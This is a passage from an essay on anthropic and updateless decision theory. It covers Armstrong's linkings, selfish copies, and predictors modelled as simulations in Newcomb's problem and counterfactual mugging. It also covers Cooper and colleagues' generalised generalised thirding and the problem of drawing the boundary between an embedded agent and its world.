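Armstrong uses *linkings* to extend the theory to copies that differ slightly. A linking is a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. "We will decide alike" is self-confirming for identical agents, but "we will decide differently" is not, since identical agents who believed it would still decide alike. An agent following anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would also accept it, then maximises expected utility given that linking.

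In Armstrong's example, each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour, and a copy that likes it values the ticket at 0.05 more. The copies can safely assume that they will decide alike if the price is below 2/3 or above 2/3 + 0.05. Between those prices, a copy that made this assumption would buy if it liked the colour and refuse if it did not, so the assumption could be false. Armstrong does not claim that his theory is ideal. Agents with different interests would also need to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, a question he leaves open.

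He concludes that probability is the wrong tool for questions about which copy one is, partly because betting arguments cannot decide between SIA and SSA. His examples do show that we cannot infer Beauty's credence from a ticket price without also knowing her aims, but ordinary bets have the same limitation. Someone who pays too much for insurance may overestimate the risk of fire or may simply hate losing money, and we do not conclude from this that fire has no probability. An agent that can decide without self-locating credences might still have good reasons to hold them.

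### What a selfish copy wants

So far the copies have shared an aim. If each instead cares only about itself, their preferences are the same when stated in the first person, but they want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists from different countries who both say "my country, right or wrong".

Armstrong finds selfishness harder to define than altruism. Suppose the incubator creates either Beauty or her duplicate Snow White on heads, with equal probability, and both of them on tails. Beauty might be what Armstrong calls physically selfish and care only about her own body, in which case nothing that happens in a world with only Snow White matters to her. Or she might be psychologically selfish and care about whichever of the two exists on heads, since that person has a mind just like hers. On tails she still cares only about herself. The policy of always buying is worth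 the following to Beauty.

| World | Probability | Total altruist | Average altruist | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The two kinds of selfishness differ only in how Beauty values a world in which she does not exist. That difference cannot affect a causal agent who is already awake and considers only her own winnings. With SIA credences, she values the ticket at ⅓(−x) + ⅔(1 − x) and pays up to 2/3 under either kind of selfishness. So if she is psychologically selfish, the causal calculation no longer agrees with the policy calculation. If Snow White worked for Beauty instead of for herself, the theorem would restore the price of 1/2, because half of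 the tickets bought on tails would then go to someone whose winnings did not count.

An earlier version of Armstrong's theory had selfish agents pay only 1/2, because it treated their position as equivalent to that of average altruists. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), the LessWrong user Beluga argued for 2/3. Beluga imagines two cells, each with a gnome who is there before the coin toss. If a person appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts that person's aims and advises them. The gnomes do not know which cell they are in, so each considers four equally likely cases. In one, the coin lands heads and the gnome's cell stays empty. In the other three a person appears, and two of those three are tails. A gnome who sees a person therefore recommends paying up to 2/3. This requires only ordinary conditioning, because the gnome exists however the coin lands.

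Beluga noticed that the gnomes give bad advice to total altruists. A gnome with a person in its cell gives tails a probability of 2/3. If it also counts the winnings of both people on tails, it recommends paying up to 4/5. This is the same double counting that led Psy-Kosh's deciders to say "yea". A commenter on the post traced the error to the gnome in an empty cell, which, unlike a total altruist, does not care about the person next door. If the gnomes share the altruist's concern even when their own cells are empty, and choose their advice before the toss, the most they recommend paying falls back to 2/3.

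The argument works for selfish people because someone who cares only about herself has nothing at stake in an empty cell. This is true of the physically selfish agent in Armstrong's table, whose expected value is the same as the gnome's, ½ − 3x/4. The argument gives a psychologically selfish person no reason to change her price. The disagreement is therefore about which of the two agents should be called selfish.

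### Whether an updateless agent can be selfish

Tickets are an easy case because no copy's purchase affects another copy's winnings. A comment on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes a harder choice. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units, since either copy will be its future self. Afterwards, the choosing copy prefers the 1 unit for itself.

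We can give both copies this choice so that their situations stay identical. If both are generous they get 2 each, and if both are selfish they get 1 each. But whatever the other does, a copy gets 1 more by being selfish, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. The best policy, being generous, therefore fails the causal test by 1 whatever credences the copies have. Copies that follow Armstrong's theory would accept the linking "we will decide alike" and be generous.

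An updateless agent can value one copy more than another. For example, its utility function could give extra weight to whoever ends up in room 1. But the copy in room 2 would have the same utility function, so it would also favour the copy in room 1. Human selfishness does not seem to work like this, since we would expect each copy of a selfish person to favour itself.

Dai asks how an agent could come to have selfish values, and describes three designs. The first agent's utility depends on its own perceptions, as with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. The second is built with a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. The third starts by caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

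Only the agent with the built-in description would be content to keep its way of deciding. The other two refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would want to change themselves if they could foresee the problem. People are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so Dai suspects that humans either belong to one of the unstable types or once did.

One commenter replied that no description is necessary, because an agent can point to itself. A computer can store the position of a piece of data on its own disk. The stored number refers to the right data on that machine, but to something else if someone moves the number to another machine. This explains how a newborn brain could have selfish values, but it does not make them stable under copying. If we copy the pointer along with the person, the two pointers refer to different people, as with Armstrong's nationalists.

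Another commenter saw no mystery, because each of us feels only our own pleasures and pains. Dai answered that this was the perception-based design, which has the instability he had already described. A third commenter proposed that infants first form the concept of a person and then learn to care about themselves and others at different rates, depending on how strongly they share other people's feelings. That may be right as psychology, but Dai also wanted to know what a person with such values should do after discovering that the values are unstable.

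Dai considers two repairs. The agent could freeze its present values and keep favouring the particular individual it now is, or it could decide that its values should never have changed in response to observations and rewind them to an earlier state. The two repairs differ when each copy must choose between 1 unit for itself and 2 for the other copy. Copies that follow causal decision theory and freeze their values after the copying still take the 1 unit each, but if they rewind to the values they had before it, they share an aim again and the theorem applies to them. Dai points out that an agent that rewinds to before its first observation is no longer selfish at all.

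He also mentions keeping the unstable values and the "irrational" decision theory that goes with them, but does not choose among these options. The case for rewinding is that the egoist would have wanted it before being copied. A copy that now cares only about itself can accept this and still see no reason to give up its 1 unit, just as someone who has seen the coin land heads can refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

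## Predictors treated as copies of the agent

The earlier problems explicitly included copies, such as a second waking, a duplicate in another room, or a test before deployment. Newcomb's problem mentions no copies, but the predictor could make its prediction by running the agent's program or a detailed simulation of its brain. An agent facing the boxes then can't rule out that it is the simulation inside the predictor, in which case its choice causes the prediction.

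### One-boxing on causal grounds

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this idea to defend one-boxing without supposing that the future affects the past. According to *Outside the Box*, an article from the physics institute FQxI, several researchers proposed the idea independently, including Radford Neal of the University of Toronto.

Suppose the predictor runs the agent once and fills the opaque box if this run takes one box. The simulated choice and the real one look the same to the agent, and each occurs once, so SIA gives the agent a credence of 1/2 in each role. (SSA agrees, because every history contains both.) In the simulation, one-boxing rather than two-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. In the real choice, it costs $1,000. As Cooper and colleagues calculate, one-boxing is therefore better by

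½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

This advantage does not depend on what the agent expects to do at the other instance, so one-boxing is the only policy that passes the causal test. The exact credence matters little, because a causal agent should take one box if its credence in being the simulation is above 1/1001.

The figure also agrees with the general link between causal value and slope. An agent that one-boxes with probability p earns $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) on average, a formula Aaronson uses to show that tossing a coin does not avoid the problem. The slope with respect to p is $999,000, and dividing it by the two instances in each run gives $499,500.

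The simulated agent never receives any money, so the argument works only if the simulated agent cares about what the real agent earns. Aaronson states this assumption in reply to a commenter, saying that even someone living in a simulated world is trying to maximise the real person's winnings. A simulated agent that cared only about itself would have no reason to one-box, and the problem would resemble those with selfish copies.

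In this reading, the agent influences either the prediction or the real choice, and does not know which. Yudkowsky and Soares instead hold that a single decision settles both. Their agent can one-box even when it is certain that it is the real agent.

### A full box that may be empty

In the transparent version of the problem, the agent sees the million before it chooses, so it seems to have nothing to gain from one-boxing. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. It fills the large box in the real room if the simulated agent takes only the large box, and leaves it empty otherwise. An agent that sees a full large box could then be either in the simulation, where there is no money, or in the real room after the simulated agent has one-boxed.

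Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes when it sees a full box. The simulation occurs once per run, and the real room has a full box with probability p. An agent that sees a full box therefore has SIA credence 1/(1 + p) that it is in the simulation and p/(1 + p) that it is in the real room. If the agent sees an empty box, it must be in the real room, and it takes both boxes for $1,000.

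In the simulation, one-boxing means that the real agent will find a full box and earn $1,001,000 − $1,000p on average instead of $1,000. In the real room, it costs $1,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

($1,000,000 − $2,000p) / (1 + p)

This is positive for every p, so the agent should always one-box. At p = 1 the advantage is $499,000.

An agent that expects to take both boxes would never see a full box in the real room. If it does see one, it is certain that it is in the simulation. Taking both boxes there would cost the real agent $1,000,000, so seeing the money gives this agent its best reason to one-box.

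The simulation also removes a difficulty about perfect predictors. Without it, an agent that sees a full box can infer, before deciding, that it will one-box. Two-boxing then has probability 0, so an evidential agent cannot work out what to expect if it two-boxes. The simulation makes two-boxing in front of a full box possible, because it can happen inside the predictor.

### Paying on tails

In Nesov's original version of counterfactual mugging, heads and tails have the opposite roles from those in Dai's version. The predictor asks the agent for $100 on tails, and on heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A causal agent would normally refuse, but LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that it might pay if it expected to play again, to improve its prospects in later rounds.

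To make its prediction on heads, suppose the predictor simulates the agent and tells it that the coin landed tails. The agent now faces the same request in two states, the simulation after heads and the real request after tails. Each has frequency 1/2, so on hearing "tails" the agent should still give heads a credence of 1/2. Paying is then worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

more than refusing, so it passes the causal test and refusing fails. The agent faces the request exactly once in every run, so SIA, SSA and ordinary conditioning all give the same credences here.

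Running more simulations raises the agent's credence that it is a simulation, but this need not lead it to accept a bad bargain. Suppose the predictor asks for $101, pays only $100, and runs two simulations on heads. The agent should refuse, because paying loses 50 cents on average. Its credence in being one of the simulations is 2/3. If each simulation could secure the whole $100, paying would appear to be worth ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101, or about $33. But if the predictor picks one of the two simulations at random and goes by its answer, each simulation affects the payment only half the time. Paying then has a causal value of ⅔ × $50 − ⅓ × $101, a loss of about 33 cents, so the agent refuses.

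If the predictor instead pays out only when both simulations pay, an agent that expects the other simulation to pay secures the whole $100 by paying, so always paying passes the causal test. Refusing also passes, and is better. This is another coordination failure like the one in Dai's road example, and it arises because the predictor combines the two answers.

The simulation argument is unlikely to settle the dispute over counterfactual mugging. People who would refuse to pay usually assume the agent knows the coin landed tails, whereas the argument for paying requires the agent to doubt this. An agent certain that it is real has no causal reason to pay. To have one, it needs a credence above 1/101 that it is being simulated, and whether it should have that credence depends on how the predictor works.

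### Predictors that are sometimes wrong

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends beyond perfect simulation. In their simplest case, the predictor is right 75% of the time, so one-boxing is worth an expected $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. One such predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result, and on heads it fills the box at random. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty.

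With SIA, the agent's credence in being simulated is 1/3, so one-boxing is better by ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667. With SSA, its credence is 1/4 and the advantage is $249,250. A causal agent therefore takes one box under either rule, but its choice would depend on the rule if the large prize were $2,500. With SIA credences it would still take one box. With SSA credences it would take both, since ¼ × $2,500 is less than ¾ × $1,000, although one-boxing would be worth $1,875 on average and two-boxing $1,625.

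Cooper and colleagues call a part of the world a *dependant* if its behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A *dependence function* D gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might adopt. If there are two actions and the agent takes one with probability p, an exact copy has D(p) = p. The 75% predictor has D(p) = 1/4 + p/2. The agent has to know these functions, which may be hard if it can also reason about its predictor.

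The dependence need not be causal. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's genes at birth. A causal agent choosing its policy the day before it faces the boxes would still favour two-boxing, because its choice could not change its genes. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless count one-boxing as the best policy because adopting it is evidence that the box is full, so their ex ante standard is evidential. They ask whether a causal agent with suitable beliefs about where it is can endorse the policy that is best by this standard.

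### Dorothea and Theodora

The main example is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with her twin by keeping quiet, or defect by testifying against her. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, and the police wake her twice to ask for her decision. She counts as cooperating only if she keeps quiet both times. Dorothea decides once, and her payoffs are as follows:

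| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Whatever Theodora does, Dorothea gains 2 by defecting. But the twins think alike, so Dorothea takes her own policy as evidence of Theodora's. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she believes that Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

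D(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora is more hesitant than her sister. If Dorothea is sure to cooperate, Theodora does so only five times in six.

We can reproduce this formula exactly with simulations. Suppose that at each waking Theodora simulates Dorothea three times, then does what the majority chose with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is simulated is 6/7.

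If Dorothea is the real one, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her act changes the majority only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating at that waking by 2/3. This benefits Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates at her other waking, which has probability D(p), and the benefit is 3. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

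(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)D(p) − (1/7) × 2

Three policies pass the causal test.

| Probability of cooperating | Expected utility | Causal advantage of cooperating | Passes the causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | −2/7 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | −2/7 | no |

Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, and her worst is to cooperate with probability 0.36. The simulations make the best policy acceptable to a causal agent, but they do not help her choose it. Always defecting is also acceptable, because one simulation that cooperated alone would not change the majority. Always cooperating is not, because a simulation that defected alone would not change the majority either, and the real Dorothea would gain 2 by defecting.

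### When simulations can reproduce a dependence

The number of simulations in such a model is partly arbitrary. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation at each waking and ignored it, her behaviour would be the same, but Dorothea's credence in being simulated would rise from 6/7 to 8/9. The extra simulations have no effect, so the causal advantage of cooperating shrinks to 7/9 of its previous size but keeps the same sign. Cooper and colleagues prove that the same policies pass the causal test in any simulation model that reproduces the dependence.

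They also determine which dependences a simulation model can reproduce. Suppose a dependant looks at N independent samples of the agent's behaviour. The probability of any particular list of acts is a product of N action probabilities. The dependant responds to each list with some fixed chance of taking each action, so its overall probability of an action is a sum of such products with no negative coefficients. Theodora's probability of cooperating, for example, is

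(5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³

Conversely, N simulations can reproduce any dependence function that can be written as a polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients and degree at most N. With two actions, a non-constant polynomial qualifies exactly when the dependant never acts with certainty while the agent is randomising.

A predictor with D(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails this test. It always fills the box for an agent that tosses a fair coin, and never fills it for an agent that does not randomise. If it worked from N simulations, it would have to leave the box empty whenever all N two-boxed, because they all two-box when p = 0. But all N simulations of an agent that tosses a fair coin also two-box with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the predictor would sometimes leave the box empty for that agent too.

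One objection is that a predictor with access to the agent's program could read off the probabilities without sampling acts. Cooper and colleagues considered letting the agent suppose that, if it is in the predictor, its newly chosen probabilities pass directly through the dependence function, but they found that this can rule out the best policy.

In one example, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes. The predictor runs the agent four times. If all four runs take the same box, the predictor puts $3 in the other one. If all four decline, it puts $3 in a box at random. Otherwise it leaves both boxes empty. The best policy is to buy a box less than 5% of the time, choosing one box nearly four times as often as the other. But an agent that favoured box 1 would want to switch entirely to box 2, whether it was the real agent or the source of the prediction. It would not want to switch from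 the best policy if it treated itself as one of the four runs.

### Matching the slope

Some dependences are not polynomials. In a second version of the twins' story, a drug confuses Dorothea with probability 0.2 and makes her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She believes this is also the probability that Theodora will cooperate at both wakings, so at each waking D(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1), which no finite number of simulations can produce. Dorothea's expected utility is 2.1 + 0.8p, so her best policy is always to cooperate.

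Theodora could approximate the square root by running Dorothea N times, noting the fraction of runs that cooperate, and applying the formula to that fraction. As N grows, her behaviour approaches D(p), and for large enough N the only policy that passes the causal test is always cooperating. For any continuous dependence, the best policies in a series of improving approximations converge to best policies of the original problem. This result is fairly weak, because other policies can also appear in the limit. Cooper and colleagues show that if the approximating functions have enough small wiggles, any policy can be the limit of policies that pass the causal test.

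A better method exploits the fact that the causal test concerns only small changes. The simulations need to match the dependence only near the policy that the agent expects to follow. If Dorothea expects always to cooperate, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √0.9, or about 0.949, and the slope of D there is about 0.422. One simulation per waking is enough to match both numbers. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. Dorothea's credence in being one of the two simulations is then 2/3, and the advantage of cooperating is

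⅔ × 1.2 − ⅓ × 1.6 ≈ 0.27

So always cooperating passes. If Dorothea had expected to follow another policy, she would have needed a different simulation model. She treats her policy as evidence of which simulations Theodora runs, and does not suppose that her act changes them. This approach works whenever the dependence functions are differentiable, meaning they have a well-defined slope everywhere.

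### Generalised generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues then drop the simulations and assign credences directly. They call their rule *generalised generalised thirding* (GGT), since "generalised thirding" is already a name for SIA. It gives each dependant j a weight ρⱼ, and the agent's credence in a state is proportional to the weight of the dependant that acts there times the state's visit frequency:

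credence in s = ρⱼ F_π(s) / (the sum of the same product over all states)

An exact copy can have a weight of 1. If every dependant is an exact copy with this weight, the rule reduces to SIA.

The agent also needs a view about what its act would do if it were a given dependant. Take the case of two actions, and let cⱼ be the probability that dependant j cooperates if the agent, acting as j, chooses to cooperate. Let dⱼ be the probability that j cooperates if the agent chooses to defect. The weight and these probabilities must satisfy

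slope of Dⱼ = ρⱼ(cⱼ − dⱼ)

p cⱼ + (1 − p)dⱼ = Dⱼ(p)

If a dependant has a larger weight, the agent is more confident that it is that dependant but thinks its act has less effect there. The weight has a minimum, because cⱼ and dⱼ must lie between 0 and 1, but no maximum. For instance, in the second version of the twins' story, we can give Theodora a weight of 2 and the drugged Dorothea a weight of 1. Theodora acts twice, so with these weights Dorothea's credence in being Theodora is 4/5 instead of 2/3. Cooperating as Theodora is worth 0.6 instead of 1.2. The overall advantage of cooperating is ⅘ × 0.6 − ⅕ × 1.6 = 0.16, so Dorothea should still cooperate.

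This is because a causal agent multiplies its credence in being a dependant by the effect of acting as that dependant. The product contains ρⱼ(cⱼ − dⱼ), which is always the slope of Dⱼ, so the choice of weight affects only the common denominator. The sum of these products over all states is the rate at which expected utility changes with the agent's policy, divided by that denominator. So if all the dependence functions are differentiable, a policy passes the causal test under GGT exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its expected utility to first order. As with exact copies, every best policy passes, but so do some that are not best. The simulation models accept the same policies wherever they apply.

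### A predictor that reacts to the slightest chance

The dependants must still randomise independently at each instance, and their behaviour must depend continuously on the agent's probabilities. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule for self-locating belief can handle every discontinuous dependence. In their counterexample, a predictor offers the agent a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if it predicted that the agent would drink with any probability above 0. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, not drinking 0, and poisoned wine −100, so the only optimal policy is never to drink.

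An agent that expects to follow this policy also expects the wine to be good. If it is the one holding the bottle, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because no one is going to drink the wine. So if it has any credence in holding the bottle, it has a causal reason to drink, and the best policy fails the test.

The theorem assumes that the belief rule meets two conditions:

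- It is *faithful*. If an exact copy of the agent exists with positive probability, the agent gives some credence to being that copy. It also believes that choosing an action as that copy makes the copy more likely to take it.
- It is not *fanciful*. The agent gives no credence to states that cannot occur under its policy.

GGT meets both conditions wherever it applies. A fanciful agent could avoid the wine by giving some credence to being in front of a poisoned bottle, even though it is certain that it never drinks. But it would be adopting this belief for the sake of the choice, with no support from its view of the world.

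Giving up both conditions does not help either. Cooper and colleagues consider a copy whose behaviour follows the agent's in tiny steps, like a staircase that closely tracks a ramp. Small changes in the agent's policy usually have no effect on such a copy. If a rule's credences cannot depend on the payoffs, and best policies always pass the rule's test, then every policy that gives both actions some probability must also pass in these problems. The test then gives the agent almost no guidance on how to choose, even though the copy is as close to exact as we like.

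### Whether there is anyone in the predictor

It may be possible to predict someone without simulating them. Commenters on Aaronson's post pointed out that the predictor only has to predict which boxes a person will take, and that a small part of the brain might determine this. One added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether people knew it and accepted it.

Aaronson replies that a person could base the choice on anything. His example is someone who counts the letters in three names from a memory of camp and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. A predictor that is reliable however people choose must be able to follow such thoughts. He therefore calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can predict everything else about you. He also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a good enough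 predictor contains you by definition.

The example shows that some people would be very hard to predict, but most people do not choose by counting letters, and a crude method may work well on them. The definition assumes the point that the objection disputes. A statistical model might predict a person's choice without seeing boxes or thinking about them, so someone who sees and thinks about boxes would seem to have good evidence of not being that model.

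Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something might depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If the prediction will match the agent's act, then perhaps the agent should treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself, even if the predictor runs no detailed simulation. They extend this to dependants that see different things. If the twins wore differently coloured shoes and Dorothea used hers to rule out being Theodora, she could again have a causal reason to depart from the best policy.

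This is easier to accept as a way of choosing than as a belief. When a predictor actually runs simulations, the number of simulations determines the SIA credences. If Theodora is an ordinary person who happens to think like her sister, no fact determines whether Dorothea's credence in being Theodora should be 6/7 or 8/9. Dorothea also doesn't need a credence to find her best policy. To work out the weights, she must already know how Theodora's behaviour depends on her own, and she can use that to calculate the expected utility of every policy directly. Cooper and colleagues would reply that they want beliefs that *justify* good policies, not just the policies themselves.

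A justification for treating predictors as copies should persuade a causal decision theorist, but the functional answer seems to count too many things as copies. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. If an agent took its policy on smoking as evidence about whether it had the gene, the gene would be a dependant. The agent would then give some credence to *being* its gene, and would have a "causal" reason not to smoke. Causal decision theorists reject that advice, because not smoking would not change whether the agent has the gene.

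## What the boundary between agent and world takes for granted

A simulation of an agent's brain and a gene that gives it a taste for cigarettes can both vary with its policy, but most people would count only the simulation as an instance of the agent. Taylor's model has no rule for telling the two apart. Whoever describes the decision problem chooses which events count as the agent acting, and the theorem about updateless policies takes that choice as given.

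In a Cartesian model, the agent stands outside the world and interacts with it only through observations and actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only with the controller. He can also hold the entire game in his mind, so he may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a button press would do in a given game. His thinking affects the game only through the buttons he presses.

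A memoryless Cartesian environment fixes several things before the agent chooses:

- which physical events are instances of the agent, and what it observes at each;
- that its policy can change while the transition probabilities stay the same;
- that it knows the states, the probabilities and the payoffs;
- that nothing in the world depends on its reasoning, except through its actions.

The proof of the theorem moves a little probability from one action to another, then recalculates expected utility with the same transition function. This is a mistake if the world also responds to the policy in some other way. Self-driving cars are a plausible example, since other drivers may take liberties with a car they know to be careful. Suppose careful driving gains the car 1 at a junction, but a car that is careful with probability c loses 3c because of how others treat it. The policy is then worth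 c − 3c = −2c, so the best policy is never to be careful. At any one junction, however, the other drivers' opinion of the car is already settled, so driving carefully gains 1 and the best policy fails the causal test. Nothing in the example suggests that the other drivers' opinions are instances of the car's program, though treating them that way might rescue the theorem.

### Where the agent ends

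We can often draw the boundary between agent and world in more than one place. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes an example from Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of how the person senses and acts, or just another object. The paper also cites Jiang (2019), which shows that even an agent's optimal policy can depend on where we draw the boundary.

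Where we draw the boundary sometimes makes no practical difference. If the absent-minded driver carries a die, we can count it as part of him or as part of his surroundings. In the first case his best policy is random, and in the second it is a deterministic response to the number he observes. The policy has the same expected payoff and passes the causal test either way.

Where the boundary is placed matters much more in Newcomb's problem. Taylor acknowledged that her model can represent this problem only if we identify the predictor's simulation as a copy of the agent. One-boxing is then the updateless policy, with the causal advantage of $499,500 calculated earlier. If the modeller instead treats the prediction as a chance event that fills the box with probability r, two-boxing earns $1,000 more whatever r is. Two-boxing is then the updateless policy and the only one that passes the causal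 test.

The theorem is true in both environments, so a two-boxer can accept its proof. She and the one-boxer disagree about which environment describes the problem. When the predictor runs the agent's program, the first environment is arguably the right description. When the predictor works from a questionnaire or a brain scan, the modeller has to choose between the environments, and that choice determines what a causal agent should do.

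### Finding oneself in a physical world

In *Naturalized induction*, Oesterheld considers whether a theory could settle this choice for the modeller. Suppose an agent has five equally likely hypotheses about the world, each a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to simple rules). Two of these worlds contain no agents, and a third contains an agent whose observations differ from our agent's. Our agent should rule out these three and give each of the other two a probability of 1/2.

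This is easy once we know which patterns of cells are agents and what they observe. But the observation is something like a number or a string of text, while the hypothesis describes only cells. Rob Bensinger calls the task of connecting the two "building phenomenological bridges".

Oesterheld uses two cases to show how much can depend on these bridges. In "One Button Per Agent", two similar agents with the same utility function sit in separate rooms. Pressing agent 1's button creates 1 unit of utility, and pressing agent 2's destroys 50. In "One Button Per World", there is only one such agent, and it lives in either world 1 or world 2. The button creates 1 unit in world 1 and destroys 50 in world 2. In both cases you know that the first agent is an instance of you, but you may be unsure about the second.

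If the two worlds are equally likely and similar agents always choose alike, pressing the button has the following value, compared with not pressing it:

| Case | Theory | The second agent could be you | The second agent could not be you |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | CDT | −24.5 | +1 |
| | EDT | −49 | −49 |
| One Button Per World | CDT | −24.5 | +1 |
| | EDT | −24.5 | +1 |

EDT's recommendation does not depend on which agent is you when both are in the same world, because your choice is evidence about the other agent's choice either way. It does depend on this when the agents are in different worlds. If the agent in world 2 could not be you, your own existence shows that you are in world 1, so it is safe to press.

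Oesterheld doubts that there is an objective answer to whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm, since no test seems able to settle it. His *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017) proposes a practical criterion, roughly that an agent should identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with it. The criterion would cover Conitzer's white and black rooms, where Beauty makes different observations but surely chooses the same way. It would also cover a predictor that never simulates anyone.

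The criterion has several difficulties, some of which Oesterheld had already described in *Naturalized induction*. Two processes can produce the same output by different steps, as merge sort and insertion sort do when they put a list in order. Matching outputs are therefore not enough if being an instance of an agent has anything to do with having its experiences. Correlation also comes in degrees, and no single number captures how two things depend on each other. Requiring a perfect correlation avoids this problem but excludes a predictor that is right 99% of the time. It also includes a light that shows which button the agent has pressed, because the light matches the agent's choice perfectly, although hardly anyone would conclude that they might be the light.

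How closely another creature must match an agent to count as an instance of it also depends on the choice. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* points out that another creature must share your entire mind to draw the same picture as you whenever you decide to draw one. Creatures that will make the same choice as you in one limited problem are much easier to find. An agent might therefore have many instances when it decides whether to cooperate and only one when it decides what to draw, which is a strange result if "instance" is supposed to determine where the agent is.

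Oesterheld also describes a version of EDT that needs no bridges. The agent reasons as if it were what he calls a "logical zombie", a fictional being outside physics, and treats its choice as evidence about anything in the real world that behaves similarly. It never has to locate itself, so it never updates on the fact that it exists. It pays in counterfactual mugging. It also refuses to press the button in One Button Per World, even if the agent in world 2 is clearly not an implementation of it. Oesterheld finds the theory elegant but admits that refusing to update on one's own existence is often counterintuitive.

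A causal agent cannot use this device, because a fictional being has no effects, so all its acts would have the same causal value. Oesterheld concludes that CDT works only if the agent can build bridges. The causal side of Taylor's theorem therefore relies on the boundary more than the updateless side does. We can find the updateless policy if we know how the outcome varies with the policy, but to apply the causal test we also need to know where in the world the agent might be.

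### An agent that can doubt what it sees

A large benefit of Taylor's way of drawing the boundary is that her agent can doubt whether its observations are true. This persuaded Demski to prefer her model to the *Bayes nets* he had been using. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. It also gives the probabilities of each variable for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

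Bayes nets show clearly how causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ. An evidential agent conditions on its act as it would on any other evidence, while a causal agent *intervenes*, setting the act directly and deleting the arrows that lead into it. In Demski's networks, observations affect the agent's beliefs, and only its beliefs affect its act. An agent that knows its own beliefs therefore learns nothing more about the causes of its act by learning what it does. Conditioning and intervening then give the same probabilities, so CDT and EDT agree.

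Demski called this view "CDT=EDT". It did not cover updateless decision theory, which still gave different answers in problems such as counterfactual mugging. He had treated updatelessness as a separate matter, assuming that one could first work out how to evaluate acts and then make the agent updateless.

He changed his mind because of the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. His arguments had required every act to have some positive probability. With a perfect predictor, this condition fails unless the agent suspects that it is in the predictor's simulation. Demski thought Bayes nets could probably represent this suspicion somehow, but only awkwardly. And if the agent has to doubt its observations in this problem, he argued, it might as well be able to do so in every problem. In Taylor's model, CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA can both endorse the updateless policy, so the one framework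 connects three theories where Bayes nets had connected two. (He later accepted Dai's correction that the three are not equivalent, since they differ in how well they coordinate.)

The unification still assumes that the agent knows its environment, so Demski asked how an agent could learn what it needs to know. Suppose it plays the transparent game many times and bases its expectations on a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes, using prices in a market of simple betting programs. The agent only sees a full box in rounds where it one-boxes, so it never learns the result of taking both boxes after seeing a full one, and its expectation for that act can be anything. The agent one-boxes if a rich enough bettor in the market predicts disaster from taking both, but if that bettor predicts a wonderful result, the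 agent takes both boxes and from then on almost never sees a full box.

Demski noticed that the agent has two kinds of evidence it is not using. It could run its own program on the input "full box" to see what it would do, and it could observe that the real box is empty in rounds where it would have taken both boxes. He hoped to combine the two in a learning algorithm, but he had not managed to make one work.

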